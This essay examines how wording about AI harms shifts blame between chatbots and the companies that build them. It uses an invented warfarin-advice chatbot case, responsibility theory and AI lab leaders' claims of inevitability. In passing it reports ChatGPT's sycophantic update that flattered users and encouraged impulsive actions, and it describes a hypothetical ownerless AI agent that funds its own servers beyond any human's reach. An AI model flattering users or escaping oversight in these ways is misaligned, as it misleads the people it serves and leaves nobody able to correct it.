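# Blaming "AI" or blaming its developer: how descriptions of AI harms shift responsibility

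## One harm, several descriptions

When a product that runs on artificial intelligence (AI) harms someone, the people who report it can describe the harm as something AI does, as something one chatbot did, or as the result of a company's decision to build, test or release the product in a certain way. Philosophers, linguists, psychologists and lawyers have each studied part of two questions: whether the description changes whom people hold responsible, and whether a company that people blame less is also less responsible. These questions now matter in practice because users and their families are suing AI companies over chatbot advice, and reporters describe the same lawsuits in quite different terms.

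The running example is an invented incident. Corvane, a software company, trains a chatbot and plans eight weeks of safety tests, including two weeks on medical questions. After a competitor announces a launch date, Corvane's executives cut the tests to three weeks, drop the medical part and release the chatbot first. Tillbrook, a pharmacy chain, pays to put the chatbot in its app. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the app whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot tells him he can, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. He bleeds internally and spends nine days in hospital. At first nobody knows whether the medical tests would have caught the mistake.

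Here are five ways to report it.

| Kind of description | Sentence | What a reader learns | What a reader does not learn | Whom the reader can blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General framing | "AI is giving patients dangerous medical advice." | The type of harm, and that it may be widespread | The product, the company, anything that happened before release | The technology, or the whole industry |
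| Agentive framing | "A chatbot told a man on warfarin that he could take ibuprofen." | What happened in the conversation | Who made the chatbot, who put it in the app, how much testing it had | The chatbot, or the man for trusting it |
| Agentless wording | "Safety testing was shortened before the release, and dangerous advice was given." | That someone cut the tests | Who cut them, who released what, where the advice came from | Somebody, if the reader goes looking |
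| Deterministic language | "As AI spreads through medicine, mistakes like this are bound to happen." | That the mistake may belong to a pattern | That Corvane had planned medical tests and dropped them | Nobody |
| Developer-specific framing | "Corvane cut its safety tests from eight weeks to three and released a chatbot that gave a man dangerous medical advice." | Who decided what, and what followed | Tillbrook's part, and whether other companies' chatbots make the same mistake | Corvane |

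General framing attributes the harm to AI as a whole and names no company or product. A single case is weak support for such a broad claim. But if testers put the warfarin question to a dozen companies' chatbots and most of them got it wrong, the general sentence would be accurate, and the sentence about Corvane would mislead by singling out one firm for a fault the industry shares.

Agentive framing makes the AI system the grammatical doer, and agentless wording names no doer. They shouldn't be ranked simply by how much they hide, because the agentless sentence in the table includes the most damaging fact in the story, the shortened tests, and the agentive one leaves it out. Deterministic language presents technical change as bound to happen whatever anyone decides. It omits Corvane's decision and also gives a reader who accepts the sentence no reason to ask whether there was one.

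Developer-specific framing describes the harm as the result of identifiable choices by a named company. The example differs from the other four in its facts as well as its grammar, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Readers may blame Corvane more after reading it because they have learned that the company cut its tests, which is a good reason to blame it. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to give every reader the same facts and change only the wording.

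### The grammar

The subject of a clause is the noun phrase that the verb agrees with, and it usually comes first. The doer is whoever or whatever carries out the action. The subject is often the doer, but not always. *The passive in English*, a guide on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives the example "John neglects the garden", where John is the subject of an active verb but does nothing to the garden. "Corvane neglected the medical tests" has the same structure, and readers will still blame Corvane.

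In a typical passive clause, the thing affected becomes the subject, and the doer either moves into a phrase with "by" or disappears. *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive* (Pullum, 2010) calls these long and short passives. "The tests were shortened by Corvane" is long, and "The tests were shortened" is short. Only the short version is agentless, and its reader can infer that some person or circumstance shortened the tests, but not which. The long version can emphasize the doer, as in "The tests were shortened by the chief executive," because the phrase with "by" has to carry information at least as new as the subject.

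In most of his article, Pullum complains about critics who see passives where there are none. The BBC, explaining how it reports school shootings sensitively, called "Five girls have died" a passive. An Irish Times writer called "mistakes happened" a passive that lets culprits avoid an apology. Both clauses are active, though neither names a doer. Corvane could also avoid naming one by announcing that "a problem arose in testing". So a researcher who measures evasion by counting passives will count long passives that name the doer and miss active clauses that do not. Pullum also defends the short passive where the doer is unknown or irrelevant, as in a remark about how sodium is usually shipped.

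Nominalizations, or nouns that replace verbs, can also hide who acted. The verb in "Corvane released the chatbot" needs a subject, but a writer can discuss the timing and consequences of "the release" without saying who released the chatbot. A possessive, as in "Corvane's release of the chatbot", names the company again.

Other descriptions use a bare category noun, such as "AI", with no article or number. Readers tend to take such a sentence as a generalization, and generalizations of this type can be true despite many exceptions. "Beavers build dams", which Pullum cites as a true one, is true even though plenty of beavers never build anything. Likewise, "AI gives dangerous medical advice" can be true even if a great many chatbots give good advice, and readers can't tell from it which ones don't. "AI" is also vague, since it can mean a technique, a product, a field of research or an industry.

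Real headlines mix these devices. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, over advice that allegedly kept him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. In the CBS News headline, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, the subject of "killed" is a nominalization, "advice", which is attributed to the product, and the company appears near the end. Bonk's (2026) headline about the same suit, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*, uses a short passive that puts the company first and omits the doer of "sued", Winters.

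An agentless clause can also be harmless when the surrounding text names the agent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (September 2026) opens with two employees who raised an alarm with top executives before OpenAI's artificial intelligence "went rogue", and continues, "They were ignored." The headline has already named OpenAI as the one that ignored them. "Went rogue", however, is agentive framing in a story about what executives decided.

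### Four things people mean by responsibility

A reader who says that Corvane is "responsible" could mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Three of them matter here, along with a fourth, accountability as political scientists use the word.

Someone or something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is one of the causes. Porter and colleagues count as a cause any necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. By this test the chatbot's answer caused the bleeding, and so did Corvane's release, Tillbrook's decision to put the chatbot in its app, and the customer's question. The decision to drop the medical tests counts only if those tests would have caught the mistake and Corvane would then have fixed it. Ordinary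 usage is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a causally responsible person as a *salient* cause of an outcome. A choice of words could plausibly change which causes are salient, but not which conditions were necessary.

Porter and colleagues set more conditions for moral blame: the party must have been a cause of the harm, been able to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. They hold that an AI system does not meet these conditions because it cannot choose to act differently. The customer could not reasonably have foreseen the danger. Corvane's executives could have kept to the eight weeks, and they had originally planned medical tests, which suggests that they saw the risk.

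A party is legally liable when the law can punish it or make it pay. The usual route in common-law countries is negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a type of harm that the duty covers. Other rules require less. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, and an employer can be liable for what an employee did. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a related study of safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without contributing causally at all.

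Accountability is different in kind because it is an arrangement between parties, so nobody can establish it by examining the incident alone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. Corvane is accountable for the shortened tests if such a body can demand the test plans, question the executives about them and impose consequences if the answers are bad.

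The incident shows how far these can separate:

- If an inquiry finds that the medical tests did not include the warfarin question, a negligence claim that rests on the shortened tests may fail, because cutting them made no difference. Many people would still blame the executives for a careless decision.
- If a court treats the chatbot as a defective product, Corvane may have to pay even if it had run all eight weeks of tests and nobody there did anything blameworthy.
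- If Corvane settles with the customer on confidential terms, it pays and explains nothing. That is money without accountability.
- If a regulator obtains the test plans, questions Corvane and then clears it, Corvane has been fully accountable and comes away with neither blame nor a bill.

Ordinary people draw some of these distinctions too. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants rate causality and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. In one version of their story, a user orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. The system's average ratings were 62 for causality and 47 for blame, while the user's were 82 and 87. Asking participants only who was "responsible" would obscure the difference between causality and blame. The term *responsibility attribution* covers any judgment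 by a person about who or what caused an outcome, deserves blame for it or should pay for it, so it helps to check which of these each study's participants were judging.

### The parties, and what a developer decides

Corvane is the developer, the company that trains a model and decides how it is tested and released. Tillbrook is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use on other people. One company often fills both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but Microsoft deployed its Bing chatbot using a model that OpenAI had developed. The customer here is both the user and the victim. In many cases these are different people, as when somebody uses a voice-cloning tool and somebody else loses money. A regulator can also have two roles, as a party that failed to set a testing rule and as the forum that asks questions afterwards.

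An AI system can cause harm, but it is not a legal person, so no one can sue it and it has no money to pay damages. In a mock-jury experiment, 36% of 199 American participants still assigned some of the fault to the AI system (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*).

Naming the developer doesn't fully identify who is responsible either, since "Corvane" stands for a board, some executives and many engineers who may have disagreed with them. Porter and colleagues accept the company's name as a starting point when nobody outside the company knows who made a decision. Winters sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

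The decisions that a developer makes, and that general or agentive framing tends to leave out, are roughly these:

- what data to train the model on;
- what training should reward, for instance accurate answers or answers that users like;
- which tests to run, for how long, and which results should block a release;
- what safeguards to add, such as a refusal to advise on drug combinations;
- when to release, and whether to release at all;
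- what to do when complaints arrive.

OpenAI has described a real sequence of this type. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic: the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped to weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. That account includes almost every item on the list and describes them as things OpenAI did. "The chatbot became sycophantic"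 would also have been true, but it would have left out OpenAI's part.

Companies also decide when to release their models. OpenAI executives told the employees in the Straits Times story that tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. That same month, the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That decision shows that a particular release need not happen, though it doesn't settle whether the field as a whole could slow down.

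### Two claims

People who object to "AI did it" usually have two claims in mind, which they often don't separate. The first is that wording changes how people assign responsibility, so readers of "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" will hold Corvane less responsible than readers who get the same facts with Corvane as the doer. The second is that when people blame Corvane less, it is less accountable, because it has to explain less or faces milder consequences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the habit of describing machines as if they were people, contains both claims. It warns that talk of a self-driving car's "poor judgment" distorts how people assign responsibility, and that in the extreme case companies could escape blame by pointing to their AI "agent".

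Wording could change whom readers blame without changing who is held accountable. Suppose readers of the agentive sentence blame Corvane somewhat less. The customer's lawyer will still sue Corvane, because the chatbot cannot be a defendant. A judge can still order the company to hand over its test plans, and the jury will see the executives' emails, not newspaper headlines. The lawsuits over ChatGPT are consistent with this. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported the death of a 31-year-old Seattle woman with epilepsy. ChatGPT is the doer in the headline, but the story's first sentence is about her family suing OpenAI.

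Still, the lawsuits people have filed are weak evidence about the ones they never considered. A customer who thinks that AI just makes mistakes may not call a lawyer, and a legislator who thinks such mistakes are bound to happen may see no point in a testing rule. Attributions can also directly affect compensation when a jury divides the fault. After Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that the AI system could not bear any fault, the jurors often moved its share to the user or the victim. This happened in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Under the American rule of comparative negligence, each percentage point of fault assigned to the victim is deducted from the victim's compensation. Blaming the AI could therefore leave the person harmed with less money, although the experiment changed who could bear fault and did not test the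 wording of the story.

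## Theories of how technology and organisations hide responsibility

The claims that wording shifts blame and that accountability suffers both predate chatbots. The first comes largely from historians and political theorists, who noticed that people talk about technology as if it acted by itself. The second comes largely from philosophers and computer scientists, who tried to work out why it is so hard to identify who is to blame when an organisation's software hurts someone. Nearly all of them argue from cases rather than experiments, so their claims about how the public reacts are mostly conjecture.

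### Technology as an independent force

Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, asked why so many modern writers describe technology as out of control. Part of the answer is that the word's meaning had broadened. Webster's unabridged dictionary defined "technology" as industrial science in 1909, but by 1961 it defined the word as all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods. Winner thought even that definition was too narrow for how people were using the word. He wrote that people had also come to accept the disruptions of technical change as inevitable because nobody asked whether there were other possibilities.

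Winner admitted that grammar leads people to treat objects as if they were alive, but he also argued that large systems really do escape the people in charge of them. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm, who had just ordered Germany's mobilisation, heard that Britain might keep France neutral and told his chief of staff, General von Moltke, to stop the westward advance. Moltke replied that the plan had taken a year to prepare and could not be changed. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who cites evidence that the army could have stopped. So the Kaiser lost control partly because an expert told him that stopping was impossible, and he didn't know enough to argue.

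Winner's argument about blame starts from ordinary ethics, which excuses a driver who hits a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a speeding car. In a large organisation, nearly everyone has an excuse of this type. The people who carried out an act can say they were following orders, and the people who gave the orders can say they did not know what was happening on the ground. When the US Army tried Lieutenant William Calley for killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, his lawyers called him a mere cipher in its machinery, while his superiors said they could not control everything in the field. "Both proximity and distance count as excuses," Winner wrote. He doubted that teaching engineers ethics would help much if they then went to work in such organisations.

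Corvane, the company in the warfarin example, fits this pattern. The engineer who took the medical tests off the schedule was following instructions, Tillbrook relied on Corvane, and the executives never saw a wrong answer about warfarin. Winner also described "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange in advance for bad news not to reach them. Cancelling the tests had the same effect, even if Corvane's executives did not intend it, because there is no alarming test result that anyone can accuse them of ignoring.

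Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, put more of the blame on the word itself. Before about 1900, Americans mostly spoke of machinery or the "mechanic arts". "Technology" caught on because they needed a name for systems such as the railroad, which included much more than locomotives. Nobody could say where such a system ended. Car technology includes the engine, but arguably also the assembly lines, the stockholders, the dealers, the road builders and the oil industry. According to Marx, this vagueness made it easy to mistake relations between people for a thing, an error philosophers call reification. Once "technology" means a car or a reactor, people overlook the owners, managers and officials who decide how to use it.

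Marx argued that the error gets worse when people make the thing the subject of an active verb. His example is the stock claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. He thought the error was worst when the subject is technology in general, which includes tools for everything people do. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," he wrote. He thought that talking as if it did relieves citizens of the burden of making decisions and leaves them feeling politically powerless.

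"AI" is just as vague. Marx's argument therefore suggests that general framing should hide Corvane more than "a chatbot told a man he could take ibuprofen", which at least refers to one product that somebody made.

His argument has two problems. A person can truthfully say the sentence about the cotton picker without denying that landowners bought the machines, so Marx can only object to where the sentence directs attention. He also had little evidence about attention. He collected titles such as "What Technology Is Doing to Us" in what he called an unscientific survey. The titles show that people talk this way, but not that readers then feel less able to decide things.

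### Why determinism survives

By the 1980s many historians and sociologists had turned against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. When they studied how the bicycle or the aeroplane got its form, they found people arguing, making choices and running into dead ends. In 2008 Sally Wyatt, who studies science and technology, asked why the view had survived, and answered that "determinism" refers to several different things. Managers and politicians use it to justify decisions, for instance when an employer says that new machines make layoffs unavoidable. A history of the bicycle doesn't refute the managers, because they aren't proposing a theory of history. Some scholars describe technology as developing apart from society even while they disown determinism. Others use determinism as a method, and start any explanation of a society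 from the tools it has. The normative version is a worry that technology is no longer under democratic control.

Wyatt's justifying kind of determinism matters most for Corvane. An executive who says that "the market was moving and we had to ship" is giving a reason for a decision, and a listener can ask whether it is a good reason. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars had long recognised determinism's antidemocratic slant, but had only recently returned to asking how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable.

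In a 2015 typology, Allan Dafoe tried to defend part of technological determinism. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so he has a professional stake in the subject, though he developed the argument as an academic. He restated it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Some of the claims called determinism are quite modest. People build political aims into objects, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that cavalry could use against riots. Systems gain momentum because people have invested money in them, which is why it is hard to make a city walkable after building it around cars. Inventions also have unintended consequences.

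Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition drives the long-run trends. Opponents of determinism liked to say that technology only opens a door, and he answers that this competition forces people through it. A group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, but the group must then adopt it or lose resources to the rival. His main case is Japan, where the Tokugawa rulers gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms. By his account this lasted roughly 200 years, until Commodore Perry arrived with steamships in 1853, and a period of revolution followed that ended with Japan modernising as fast as it could.

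The case also shows how loose the constraint can be. Japan held out for two centuries, though Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea gave it leeway that a country on the steppes would not have had. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined, and that what people build locally depends on them and their ideas. The competitor's launch date is the kind of pressure his theory describes, but the theory is about whole societies over decades or centuries. It might explain why somebody was going to sell a medical chatbot, but it can't explain why this one got three weeks of testing instead of eight.

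Wiblin asked whether opponents of determinism were objecting to people who excuse themselves by saying they have no choice. Dafoe agreed that this is a common argument and that critics now apply it to AI, arguing that talk of inevitability deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. He replied that giving people a naive picture of what they can change doesn't help them, because they will spend their effort where the system resists just as strongly. That seems right when the outcome is inevitable, but when it isn't, as perhaps with Moltke's trains, talk of inevitability stops people from trying to change things they might have changed.

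Technology's critics make deterministic claims as well. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) describes determinism as the belief that doing one thing must lead to a particular outcome. By that standard, "social media will destroy democracy" is as deterministic as the promise that social media will connect the world. Critics have their own incentives to make such claims, which appeal to funders and make for good opinion pieces. boyd would rather people asked which futures a technology makes more or less likely, without assuming that any future is possible. A doctor does the same when considering how chemotherapy is likely to affect a particular patient.

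A campaigner who warns that AI will kill patients and a salesman who promises that AI will cure them both leave out Corvane entirely. Real cases tend to be less absolute. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History* gives the example of a video lecture titled "AI could wipe out the working class", which the American senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. The word "could" keeps the title from being deterministic, but the title still names AI as the cause and doesn't mention employers.

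### Many hands, bugs and scapegoats

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected the simpler approaches of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole body collectively.

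*A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education, also warns that the search for one bad individual can hide serious faults in a system and be unfair to the person blamed. Reinhart, in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, separates the problem of many hands from that of many causes, in which a complicated project does harm through a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. If Corvane's problem is many hands, an inquiry can fix a lot of it by obtaining the emails and finding out who cut the tests. If it is many causes, the inquiry might learn exactly who did what and still find no decision that anyone should have made differently.

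Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people deserve blame when their faulty actions cause harm, and she called people accountable when they step forward to answer for such harms. She named four barriers to accountability, each of which hides something different. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the barriers for machine learning.

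| Barrier | What it hides | What someone could say about the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | "Our engineers, our data suppliers and Tillbrook's app team all had a part in this." |
| Bugs | Whether anyone was at fault | "Every chatbot makes mistakes." |
| The computer as scapegoat | That a person or company had a choice | "The chatbot gave him bad advice." |
| Ownership without liability | Who must answer for the product | "Our terms of service tell users not to rely on it for medical advice." |

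All four statements could be true, which is why they work as well as they do.

Machine learning increases the number of people involved. One group chooses the data, another picks the type of model, others run the training many times and select the best result, and another group monitors the model after release. Many companies also start from a model trained by many people at another company. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call tracing these harms "an addressable technical challenge", and keeping records would help to meet it.

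The use of bugs as an excuse has changed more. In 1996, Cooper and colleagues suggest, it may have been obvious that a company calling its error a bug was dodging blame. Errors in machine learning are statistical, so a developer can say with some justification that they are inherent to the method. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time. When it misses a tumour, the developers can reply that it is performing as they said it would. If a patient doesn't accept that explanation, they can call the miss a bug, and if nobody believes that, they can go back to citing the system's average accuracy.

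Suppose Corvane had advertised that its chatbot answers 94% of drug questions correctly. The answer about ibuprofen would then be one of the expected 6% of errors. Even if that particular error was unavoidable, somebody at Corvane would still have decided that 94% was good enough and that the errors could include deadly drug combinations. What counts as unavoidable also changes as tools improve, so a mistake that was bad luck one year may be negligence a few years later. Engineers also don't have to accept that a type of error is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have treated unfair discrimination by their models as an inherent flaw, but many of them began designing training methods to reduce it.

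Scapegoating is the barrier most closely related to wording. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since both contribute to the harm without intending it. She also proposed that once people have found one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. Experimenters can test this psychological claim. Cooper and colleagues extend the point about scapegoating to friendly-sounding phrases such as the popular slogan "accountable algorithms", which implies that the algorithm can answer for harm, when only its developers, owners and operators can.

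Companies claim strong ownership rights over their software while disclaiming liability for what it does, and they cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to inspect it. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if no one proves fault. This would spare the customer from working out who among Corvane's many hands was at fault, but it would not get him an explanation.

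The barriers don't always prevent accountability. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applies all four to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to massive overdoses in the 1980s. After those accidents, the Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

### The responsibility gap

A thorough inquiry could get past most of these obstacles, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines it would find nobody to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that accounts of moral responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. Matthias thought that learning machines break this pattern. In his view, it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person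 can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour in ways its maker cannot predict, so nobody has enough control to deserve the blame when it does harm. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought that society would have to either give up such machines or accept the gap.

Winner quotes an earlier version of this idea from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote that a programmer may set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so neither fully knows what will follow nor has "full responsibility and credit" for it. Winner suspects that Minsky was thinking of successes, such as a program that plays checkers brilliantly, and asks what would stop such a program from developing "a lethal edge".

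Corvane could not have predicted the exact sentence that the customer read, but it could predict that a chatbot would sometimes give dangerous advice about medicines, and it had set aside two weeks to look for such advice. Critics of the responsibility gap emphasise this difference. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a gap opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. In 2021, Daniel Tigard denied that there is a gap, because people have several ways of holding one another responsible, including demanding an answer. On this view, a company that knowingly releases something unpredictable can answer for taking that risk.

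The critics seem right about Corvane, but their argument is harder to apply to an example in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If volunteers around the world wrote its code, there may be no practical way to find anyone to sue. The paper draws on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. It suggests giving such agents a limited legal personhood, so that a court could seize an agent's money or isolate its software.

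Legal personhood makes sense for an AI agent that has no owner. But Corvane is easy to find, and if it could transfer its liabilities to a chatbot with little money, the law would create the very gap in liability that personhood was supposed to fill. Whether people *should* blame anyone when an AI has no owner is a real philosophical question, but it has little to do with most current lawsuits, which involve an identifiable developer.

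### Blaming the nearest person, and pointing at the machine

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued that when something goes wrong, people often blame the human who was closest to the machine. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Operators and pilots took much of the blame, although the design of the controls and automation had limited what they could understand or do.

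Suppose Tillbrook has a pharmacist on duty who must review every conversation the app flags, several hundred per shift, and she approves the ibuprofen answer after a glance. Elish would expect people to blame the pharmacist for carelessness, though the pharmacist had almost no chance of catching the mistake and no say in how the app worked. Without a pharmacist, the nearest human is the customer, who would be blamed for not asking a doctor. Cooper and colleagues call this "the human user as scapegoat", and give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot. The mock jurors who moved the AI system's share of fault to the user or victim behaved roughly as Elish would expect, though only after Nguyen and colleagues told them the AI could bear none.

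Elish's argument is hard to reconcile with Winner's, because Winner thought that closeness served as an excuse. Calley's lawyers offered that excuse, but the court convicted him, and no court convicted any of his superiors. Evidently an excuse can be available without being accepted, and the people at the top may have a better chance of having theirs accepted.

Responsibility can be hidden without bad faith, but somebody can also use a machine as cover. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called this *agency laundering* in 2019. A party that owes an account of a morally suspect result attributes the result to a technology, and so obscures its own part in producing it. One of their examples is Facebook, whose advertising system let buyers target antisemitic categories. An algorithm generated the categories, but Facebook had built a system that turned whatever users typed about themselves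 into something advertisers could buy.

If a regulator asked Corvane why it had dropped the medical tests and it replied that "the model produced an inaccurate response", Corvane would be laundering its agency. The reply would be true but wouldn't answer the question. A reporter who wrote the same words wouldn't be laundering agency, because she didn't release the chatbot and owes nobody an explanation for it, though she might help Corvane without meaning to. Whether the sentence is an evasion or a plain report depends on who says it and what they were asked, so researchers can't tell the two apart by counting sentences.

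Masley disputes the idea that computers make accountability harder. *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* compares people who lose their grip on reality while using ChatGPT with people who do so while reading each other's posts online. The strangers who wrote the posts stay anonymous and suffer no consequences, whereas OpenAI is heavily condemned for each new case. A large company is easy to identify and pressure, and it can reprogram its product.

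This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that software always shields people from responsibility, but much depends on what the software is compared with. If one of Tillbrook's own pharmacists had told the customer to take ibuprofen, he would have known her employer's name, the law would have recognised her duty of care, and she could have explained her advice. Holding someone responsible is harder for him with the chatbot than with a pharmacist, even if it is easier than with a stranger on a forum.

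### What an experiment could check

These theories disagree about where the blame goes, so experiments that hold the facts fixed can partly tell them apart.

- On Marx's account, readers should blame Corvane less when "AI" is the subject of the sentence than when "Corvane" is, and "AI" should lower the blame by more than "the chatbot" does.
- If Nissenbaum is right about scapegoats, readers who already have the chatbot's mistake as an explanation should give too little weight to the shortened tests, even when the story mentions them. The grammar may matter less than which cause they hear about first.
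- Calling the mistake an inevitable bug should lower blame for everyone, whereas scapegoating should move it to the AI system. To see the difference, researchers must rate each party separately. Many surveys instead use *forced allocation*, in which respondents divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties, so the total cannot fall.
- If many hands dilute blame, then naming Corvane's data suppliers and Tillbrook's app team should lower the blame on Corvane's executives, although they did exactly the same thing. Forced allocation would tend to produce this result by arithmetic alone.
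- Following Elish, adding the overworked pharmacist to the story should protect Corvane, and should do so even if readers learn that she had no real chance to catch the error.
- If Masley is right that corporate software makes an easy target, agentive framing should cost little accountability when everyone knows who makes the product. "ChatGPT" should lead readers back to OpenAI much more reliably than "a chatbot" leads them to Corvane.

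Matthias's argument is harder to test because it concerns whom it is fair to blame. If survey respondents blame Corvane for something nobody could have predicted, Matthias can answer that they are being unfair. Marx's larger claim, that such talk leaves citizens feeling powerless, is testable in principle, but not with blame ratings. Researchers would have to ask readers whether they think a rule on medical testing is worth having, and ideally check whether any of them later ask for one.

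## The argument over whether AI progress is inevitable

Deterministic language misleads people only when events could have gone otherwise. If some company was always going to put a careless medical chatbot in front of the man on warfarin, a reader who accepts the outcome as unavoidable is roughly right, though she may still be wrong about Corvane. Experiments can test whether deterministic language makes people more accepting of such outcomes, but whether the language is true is a separate question. Some of the most prominent people arguing that it is true run the companies whose responsibility is at stake.

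### What the heads of the labs have written

In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal gain takes several times the resources of the last. But he thought the economic value of each gain grows even faster, and he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future, which is a forecast about what investors will decide. By June he sounded more certain. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns, and that technological progress would keep accelerating. He also wrote that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" was building a brain for the world.

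Neither essay is entirely deterministic. Altman wrote in February that public policy and collective opinion about integrating AI into society "matter a lot", and that greater equality did not seem "technologically determined". He also said that OpenAI launches products early and often partly to give society and the technology time to adapt to each other. Mostly, though, he leaves open what society does with AI and treats it as settled that the labs will keep building it.

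In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called progress in the underlying technology "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". He thought people could still change the order in which companies build things, the uses they choose and the details of release. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop. He called the belief that AI doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, but the belief that nobody can slow AI down might be self-fulfilling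 too.

Anthropic has written a version of this argument into company policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite on 24 February. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to study safety. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up its unconditional promise because of what it expects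 competitors to do.

The policy still contains conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good. Neither promise covers the case Anthropic is worried about, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

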